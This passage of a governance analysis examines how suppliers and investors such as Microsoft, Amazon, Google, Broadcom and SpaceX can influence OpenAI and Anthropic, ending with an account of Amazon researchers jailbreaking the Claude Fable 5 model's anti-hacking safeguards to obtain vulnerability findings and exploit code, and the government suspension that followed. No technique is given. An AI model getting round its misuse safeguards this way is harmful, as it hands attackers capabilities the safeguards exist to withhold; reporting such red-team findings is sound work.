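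It is unclear whether the board still exists. Under the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of directors oversees the process. Microsoft has no part in this process, and its April 2026 announcement covers cloud supply, licences and revenue but does not mention joint safety review. The board may have lapsed, in which case Microsoft has lost its formal say over releases but kept its licence to the models.

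### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted 4–0 to fire Altman. The directors relied partly on a report in which Sutskever, a fellow director, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unfit for developing safe AGI. Microsoft's India test had been one of the warning signs for the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

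Toner testified that the board did not consult Microsoft or any other investor or customer (Lopatto, 2026). It didn't have to, because Microsoft's investment came without a vote. Nadella told the court that the news surprised him and that the directors never gave him clear reasons for their decision.

Microsoft started preparing at once to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, as The American Bazaar reported. The order of events over the next few days matters for judging how much difference this made:

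- Over the weekend, investors and OpenAI executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday night it named a new interim chief executive.
- Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.
- On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. It noted that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever.
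- Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

Pressure had failed on Sunday, before the job offer, but succeeded by Tuesday. This suggests the offer mattered, although the letter arrived at almost the same time and nobody can fully separate their effects.

Microsoft could make this offer because it owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to the technology. A researcher who moved there could have carried on with much the same work, while staff who left for a new start-up would first have had to find chips and money. In a podcast interview that Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer put the remark to him at trial as a sign of control, Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology,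 and about reassuring customers that it would survive if OpenAI collapsed.

He described no threat to cut off OpenAI's computers, and Microsoft had little need of one, because the directors could see that they might soon be running a lab with no staff. Microsoft had also promised much of its money in instalments. By June 2026 it had still paid only $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion, so a board at odds with Microsoft in 2023 had reason to worry about the rest.

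But the employees had their own reasons. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would have been at risk if the company had no leader. Most of them also seem to have thought the firing was a mistake, or at least badly explained. Murati supported Altman's return despite her complaints about him, because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Sutskever told the court that he changed his vote because he feared the upheaval would destroy the company, and he called his attempt to save it "a Hail Mary".

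The staff could also have gone elsewhere. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also feared that employees would leave "en masse", which he said would be bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. His fear suggests that Microsoft did not control the staff's decision.

On balance, the employees' threat to leave forced the board to give in, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made that threat easy to carry out. Some researchers would surely have left without the offer, but they would have gone over weeks and to several employers, and the board might have held out against such a slow loss of staff. If Microsoft had made the offer but the employees had not signed their letter, Altman and Brockman would have gone to Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff would have stayed.

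Nadella could have used the same position to support the directors, by promising them compute and declining to hire OpenAI's staff. He had little reason to, since they wouldn't tell him what Altman had done and Microsoft stood to lose billions if OpenAI failed. The directors considered merging with Anthropic, a rival lab, and making its head, Dario Amodei, their chief executive, but they had no ally with compute to spare.

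Microsoft also had some influence over the choice of new directors, though it had no formal right to choose or veto anyone. In a text thread with Altman about candidates, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on the board, which made another surprise less likely. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were looking into the partnership by then, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave.

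### Who may declare AGI

Under the original agreements, Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board alone decided when the company had reached it. The clause was partly a safeguard, because if OpenAI built something powerful enough to reshape the economy, directors with a duty to the public could keep it from Microsoft, the company's biggest commercial partner. The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The two companies reportedly also agreed on a financial test that has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. It defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit, according to a December 2024 report in The Information.

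The October 2025 agreement removed most of the safeguard. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products after AGI, subject to unspecified safety guardrails. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

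In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The April amendment then made the revenue share run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was now dead. That seems right for payments, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to them.

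Fixed dates have one safety advantage, because neither company now gains or loses revenue-share payments by arguing over what a model can do. They also mean that OpenAI's directors can no longer withhold a system from Microsoft simply by declaring it AGI.

The revenue share slightly reduces the amount OpenAI loses by being cautious. Suppose that delaying a model for extra tests reduces OpenAI's sales before 2030 by $10 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $2 billion less, so its own loss would be $8 billion. This holds only if total payments stay below the cap, whose size neither company has announced. If OpenAI would reach the cap anyway, a delay only postpones Microsoft's money. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services, however, increases the pressure to avoid delays, because OpenAI needs sales to pay its bills.

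### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI could not restructure without satisfying two state officials. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, are responsible for protecting charitable assets, and either could have gone to court to block the plan. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both relied on commitments from the company. The main ones on safety are these:

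- On questions of safety and security, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt its release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
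- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

These terms partly offset the incentives created by Microsoft's stake. A shareholder with 25% of a company can normally expect its directors to care about the share price, but OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore it when deciding whether a model is safe. The attorneys general can also enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them, which outside researchers and employees cannot do.

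The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. Courthouse News reported that by the time of the 2026 trial, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. The terms gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit. The nonprofit also held around 26% of the company when the deal closed, so most of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. In addition, the committee can halt only what it knows about, and in 2022 the directors learned of the India test by chance.

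It isn't clear how a halt would affect Microsoft. The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. As the India test shows, Microsoft could already hold a copy of a model when the committee stops its release. The licence would then determine whether Microsoft could put the model into its own products, but the two companies have published only summaries of that licence.

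### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue goes to Microsoft, according to a widely repeated statistic. The newsletter capefearadvisors gives this figure in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and credits it to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron saw OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times independently verified. His article doesn't state the percentage, but it reports that $6.047 billion of OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is 80.6%.

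Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells. For OpenAI this consists largely of running models for its users, and it leaves out research and training. The other lines look different:

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
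| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| All costs | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Half of all costs is therefore the better measure of how much OpenAI relied on Microsoft. Microsoft still received $17.2 billion from OpenAI in 2025, more than OpenAI's total revenue of $13.07 billion. Part of that payment may be Microsoft's share of revenue, which Zitron's figures do not separate from payments for computing.

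OpenAI is a big but not indispensable customer for Microsoft. Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of the company's total. The share rose to about 11% in the following quarter, when OpenAI brought in $10 billion, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). At the end of June, OpenAI had yet to pay $6.0 billion of the revenue that Microsoft had already recorded.

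OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI business is far larger. Bloomberg estimated it at about 70% of AI sales for the year, in an analysis quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. The estimate depends on a guess about how fast Microsoft's AI revenue grew, because Microsoft doesn't publish the annual total. OpenAI also accounted for 45%, or about $280 billion, of the $625 billion of work that customers had contracted for but not yet paid for, according to TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter*. An executive who proposed suspending OpenAI would put those expected sales in doubt.

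These figures allow a rough estimate of what a supplier check would cost Microsoft. If Microsoft suspended service to OpenAI for three months and lost $10 billion of revenue, it would lose $6.8 billion of profit at its overall gross margin of 68%, though probably less in practice because AI computing is expensive to provide. If OpenAI's value also fell by 10% from the $500 billion implied by the October 2025 deal, Microsoft's one-quarter stake would lose $12.5 billion. The total loss would be about $19 billion, nearly two thirds of it from the shares. A 10% fall from a higher valuation would increase that loss.

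A suspension would also achieve less than in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, because OpenAI could now move some of its work to several others. What Microsoft can learn through its licence and embedded staff may now be more useful than the power to suspend. Microsoft could warn Kolter's committee or an attorney general without necessarily losing any sales, though its contracts with OpenAI would determine how much it could disclose.

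## Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders without votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys compute from several suppliers, whereas OpenAI relied on one for years. Most of Anthropic's large suppliers own shares in it that carry no general vote. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to disclose who owned it and what it had promised its suppliers. It also filed several of the supplier contracts, with large parts blacked out.

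### What Amazon and Google own

After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to the final prospectus of 19 November, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, their stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced a day later that its underwriters had exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares, which reduces the stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

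Amazon also holds convertible notes with a face value of $6.2 billion. According to capefearadvisors, they convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each, and those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. Full conversion would give Amazon 23.6% of the company, but Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake stays within 12%. It chose not to waive this cap for the offering, so it received only about 293 million of the shares. It can convert more at the end of each quarter if the cap leaves room, and Anthropic will repay any notes left at maturity in cash.

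One holder's 14.6% stake appears to exceed its 12% cap. The most likely explanation is that the cap is based on a larger share count, including some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which makes every holding a smaller percentage.

The cap limits Amazon's shareholding much more than its financial exposure to Anthropic. As long as the share price stays far above $3.37, the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares would. If the price fell by 10% from $83, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares and another $13 billion on its notes. When Amazon considers a supplier check, its financial stake is therefore closer to 23.6% than to 14.6%.

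These sums already affect the investors' published results. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private investments added $62.9 billion to its results, and Anthropic accounted for most of that, according to Lichtenberg. Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake. Now that the shares trade daily, an executive whose decision cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would probably have to explain the loss at the next quarterly results.

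### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
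| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders therefore decide any question that goes to shareholders generally, including who fills a minority of the board seats. The trust fills the majority. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. OpenAI's nonprofit also appoints its company's board, but it owns about a quarter of the company, which gives it a financial reason to worry about the company's value that Anthropic's trust doesn't have.

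The trust may be weaker than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust won't really run Anthropic until enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Other contracts also concentrate votes among insiders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities, and that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

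Amazon and Google would not have much power over Anthropic even if their shares carried votes. The founders' share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the ordinary shares, so they would have about 14% of the vote (28% of the remaining 49.9%). The trust would also still choose most of the directors. The founders' share and the trust therefore do far more than the non-voting stock to keep suppliers from controlling Anthropic.

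### The $26 billion placement

Alongside the public offering, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Class N shares at the same $83. Together they received 2.37% of the company.

| Buyer | What it provides to Anthropic | Paid | Loss on these shares if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU chips and cloud services | $10.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Nvidia | AI chips | $10.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
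| AMD | AI chips | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Broadcom | Leased TPU hardware | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| Micron | High-bandwidth memory, mostly through chip companies | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | $1.0 billion | $100 million |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing, through chip companies | $0.5 billion | $50 million |

At least two of the buyers were carrying out earlier deals. AMD had agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as part of a contract to supply it with hardware, and the placement accounts for half of that. Google was using an option from a financing agreement signed earlier in 2026. Capefearadvisors suspects that Nvidia was doing something similar, since it had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. AMD's deal is the clearest case of circular financing among these, because one contract covers both the chips it will sell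 and the shares it will buy.

With the placement, Anthropic has a shareholder at three of the chokepoints in the supply chain: advanced fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and chip design. The placement itself probably does little harm to compute governance. A company the size of TSMC would hardly notice a $50 million loss, so its Anthropic shares give it almost no reason to resist a rule on advanced chips or to interpret one loosely. TSMC and Micron have much more to lose from such a rule through lower sales, as they did before they owned any of Anthropic. Google has more at stake as a shareholder, since its whole stake is about 15 times what it bought in the placement.

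### Broadcom as landlord, lender and guarantor

Broadcom helps Google develop its TPU chips and has become one of Anthropic's most important creditors. Anthropic has agreed to a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU computing capacity. Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of that sum, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

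None of the $42 billion will reach Anthropic as cash. Rijo, citing the filed contract, explains that Anthropic can cover quarterly rent by giving Broadcom a note, or a promise to pay later. The note carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Each quarter, the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid. If Anthropic covered $2 billion of rent with a note and left it for five years, it would owe about $3.1 billion at the lower rate and $3.8 billion at the higher one. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could end up with a far larger stake than the one it bought in the placement.

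Broadcom has also taken on some of the risk that other lenders face from Anthropic. In a separate deal in June 2026, investors financed the purchase of $35 billion of TPUs for Anthropic to lease. Forkast reports that Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, about $30 billion. If Anthropic stops paying rent, or the used chips sell for less than expected, Broadcom makes up the difference.

If Anthropic took a big risk and won, an ordinary lender would get only its money back with interest, while a ruinous accident could wipe out the loan. That should make lenders more cautious than shareholders, although Broadcom's right to convert its notes gives it some of the upside too. But Broadcom also needs the rent to keep coming. It would probably welcome cheap precautions against disaster but be unhappy if Anthropic held back a profitable model for a year.

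Broadcom's powers as a lender would do little to make Anthropic act safely. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease fall due at once, just when it could no longer rely fully on the $42 billion to pay. That could put the lab in serious financial trouble, but Broadcom could use these powers to enforce safety only if unsafe conduct counted as a default, and nothing in the published accounts of the deal suggests that it does.

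### Money that depends on milestones

Google and Amazon have each promised money that Anthropic gets only if it meets certain targets. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion to be paid at once and $30 billion as Anthropic reached milestones, according to Fortune (2026). The contracts Rijo examined tie Google's later payments to Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's to computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how hard they will be to meet. In July, Amazon still had $15 billion to provide, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report.

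A revenue target makes it more expensive to hold back a model. Suppose Anthropic delays a release for extra tests, sells less that year and misses a target worth $10 billion. Because Google's money is an investment, missing the target would cost Anthropic only what it takes to raise the same sum elsewhere. If it borrowed the money for a year at the 9% Broadcom charges, that would be $900 million, on top of the lost sales. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the extra $900 million is too small to be a reason to release an unsafe model.

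Under capacity targets, a delayed release need not put Amazon's money at risk, because a lab can keep installing chips while it holds back a finished model. Training fewer or smaller models might, if it led Anthropic to take less capacity. Amazon's terms therefore interfere less with safety testing than Google's do, but more with any attempt to slow the growth of compute.

Both kinds of target matter less than they did before the offering. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic then raised $91.6 billion from the public and $26 billion from the seven suppliers. With that much money, it can afford to miss a milestone or two. The terms still give a clue to what the investors want. Amazon's capacity targets suggest that it cares more about selling compute than about slowing the AI race.

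### Buying from the clouds and selling through them

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes both sums "regardless of actual usage". That averages $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments, including those to Broadcom, SpaceX and others, at roughly $800 billion.

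Anthropic can't threaten to take its business elsewhere as convincingly as an ordinary customer could, because it would have to pay Amazon and Google anyway. It does have some flexibility, since it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and can move work from one kind to another, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) notes. If one cloud company cut it off, the others could take over part of the load, provided they had spare machines.

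The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same period of 2025 but up from 11% in 2023.

This gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft a check on Anthropic that a company only renting out computing power lacks. Suspending a lab's account stops everything the lab does on that cloud. But a cloud company could presumably stop offering one Claude model it thought dangerous and leave Anthropic's other work alone, if its contract allowed this. Some customers would then buy the model from Anthropic or another cloud, so withdrawing it would reduce its use without ending it. A cautious executive might be willing to take this step because it would cost less than a suspension and be more selective.

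Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warns that the three companies may prioritize their own need for compute or that of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". They can also see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms, and might use what they learn about its operations to improve their own models. Anthropic also warns that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier could affect its access to compute. Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into these partnerships as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

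Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that any supplier has behaved this way. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might treat it too harshly, but the public has more reason to fear that they will be too lenient. A supplier could do both, by charging Anthropic too much and ignoring a safety failure. Amazon warned about Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, which is some evidence that a large stake doesn't always keep a supplier quiet.

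The phrase about competitors especially fits Amazon, which has also invested in OpenAI and planned to put in $50 billion. In principle, this means Amazon would lose less by acting against Anthropic, since OpenAI would gain some of the customers Anthropic lost, but the effect is probably small. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on its shares and notes. Even if Amazon had invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI and the stake were still worth that much, OpenAI's value would have to rise by 58% to offset the loss.

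Amazon's investment in OpenAI is more likely to matter when compute runs short and Amazon has to decide which lab gets the next batch of chips. As a shareholder, Amazon would gain more from helping Anthropic, but OpenAI might offer to pay more for the chips.

### SpaceX and the 90-day exit

SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, but it owns the rival lab xAI, which it bought in February 2026. In May it rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips that was built to train xAI's Grok models. The site was available because xAI had already moved its training to a second one, Colossus 2.

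*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that each company filed. In June the price was $1.25 billion a month, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The computing could therefore end in April 2027 at the earliest under the first agreement and in late May under the second.

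At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expects to spend about $45.8 billion on its longer-term commitments to all its other suppliers in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If SpaceX gave notice early in 2027, Anthropic would have trouble replacing the lost capacity, because much of the capacity that might replace it will arrive only later, and some still depends on other companies finding finance, sites or permits.

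Soon after the announcement, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity" (quoted by Willison). He added that SpaceX had a further right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI did anything to harm humanity, which would give the supplier a direct check on Anthropic. However, Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and couldn't establish whether the contract contained one.

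The filings since then don't support Musk's claim. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from both companies include the 90-day exit but no right to withdraw over harm. In June, SpaceX argued to the securities regulator that it didn't have to file the contract, and none of the 33 exhibits that Rijo listed in October is a SpaceX agreement. A private clause may exist, but the public evidence shows only a general right to leave, which SpaceX could use over a safety concern or for any other reason.

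The difference between a notice period and a harm clause matters most in an emergency. SpaceX apparently can't give notice until January, and Anthropic would keep the computers for 90 days after any notice. Suppose Anthropic discovered in February that one of its models was helping people build weapons, and refused to withdraw it. Even if SpaceX gave notice immediately, Anthropic could keep running the model on those computers until May. An actual harm clause might let SpaceX act within hours, although someone would have to define harm, and a court might later have to decide whether Musk had been right to invoke the clause.

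SpaceX could withdraw more cheaply than Amazon or Google, because it wouldn't lose money on any shares. It told the regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. Withdrawing would still be risky, because more than half of SpaceX's income now comes from renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

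Musk also has many reasons unrelated to safety to end the deal. He has said that SpaceX itself asked for the short lease and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could cancel and then offer the same machines at two or three times the price (IT之家, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026). Musk replied that the cancellation clause works both ways, since SpaceX will earn less if compute becomes cheap. He had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal, and decided it was trustworthy after about a week of meetings with its senior staff. If he ended the deal in 2027, saying that Claude had become a danger to humanity, outsiders would need to see his evidence before treating the withdrawal as a safety measure.

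### How much influence the missing votes remove

Without votes, a supplier can't elect a director, help replace the chief executive or block a merger. At Anthropic, the founders' share would have prevented most of this anyway. The law may require a vote of Class N holders on a few matters, such as a charter change that would harm their class in particular, but these are unlikely to include safety decisions.

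A shareholder without votes can still threaten to sell. Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, and the placement buyers didn't promise to hold theirs for any set period. A large sale would lower the share price, which would hurt employees who own stock and make raising money more expensive for Anthropic. But it would also reduce the value of the seller's remaining shares, which makes the threat hard to believe from Amazon or Google. The smaller holders don't own enough for a sale to matter much.

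Suppliers have stronger influence through their contracts. Google rewards Anthropic for meeting revenue targets, Broadcom can raise the interest on new notes after a breach, and each cloud company has some say over how many customers Claude reaches. SpaceX's exit right may be the most powerful of these terms. None of them depends on a vote, and a supplier with no shares could hold most of them.

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff still helped bring Sam Altman back. Amazon or Google would find that harder to repeat at Anthropic. Their right to resell Claude is much narrower than Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved to Amazon might have to start again without Anthropic's models. Anthropic's board could also turn to other suppliers for compute, which OpenAI's directors could not easily do. Using several suppliers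 therefore probably protects Anthropic's independence more than non-voting shares do, at least while some suppliers have spare capacity.

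## Amazon's warning about Fable 5 and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In June 2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, told the US government about a weakness in Claude Fable 5, the lab's newest public model. About a day later the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company in March for refusing to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Amazon's report is the best-known case of an investor and supplier exposing a problem at a frontier lab. The Pentagon dispute shows how a government could use suppliers against a lab that keeps a safety commitment.

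### Four days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. It is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. A technique that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Anthropic gave its side on the record in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, after the dispute ended, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most other details come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), whose sources mostly spoke anonymously.

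| When (US Eastern time) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | On the record |
| By Thursday 11 June | Amazon researchers find a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon tells Anthropic | Anthropic confirms the finding; the notice comes from press reports |
| Thursday | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it on a White House call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
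| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls | On the record |
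| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Suspension on the record; time from press reports |

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

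The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The Anthropic source told Axios that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and a source close to the company said officials had known about the release in advance and had not objected. But David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, wrote in a public post that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

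Amazon has never publicly confirmed Jassy's calls. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks, and that "we don't share the details of these discussions." But several news organisations reported his role separately, including Reuters in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), so the reports are probably true. There is less evidence for a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

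### How serious the flaw was

In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic therefore argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new.

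It also said that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon had bypassed the filters only within that margin, without reaching the dangerous abilities they were meant to block. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, thought the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. He said he had staged a complete ransomware attack with a weaker Claude model. His account supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was not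 unique, but it also raises concerns about the safety of Claude models.

Officials worried more about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

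Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have triggered action that part of the government already wanted to take.

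Anthropic seems to have been right about this particular jailbreak. It named the public models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison, and the outside expert who read the report agreed with Anthropic. But even a minor jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, and the next one might unlock something more serious. That was a good reason to demand a quick fix, but a much weaker one to cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, particularly since no lab knows how to make a jailbreak-proof model.

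### How Anthropic got its models back

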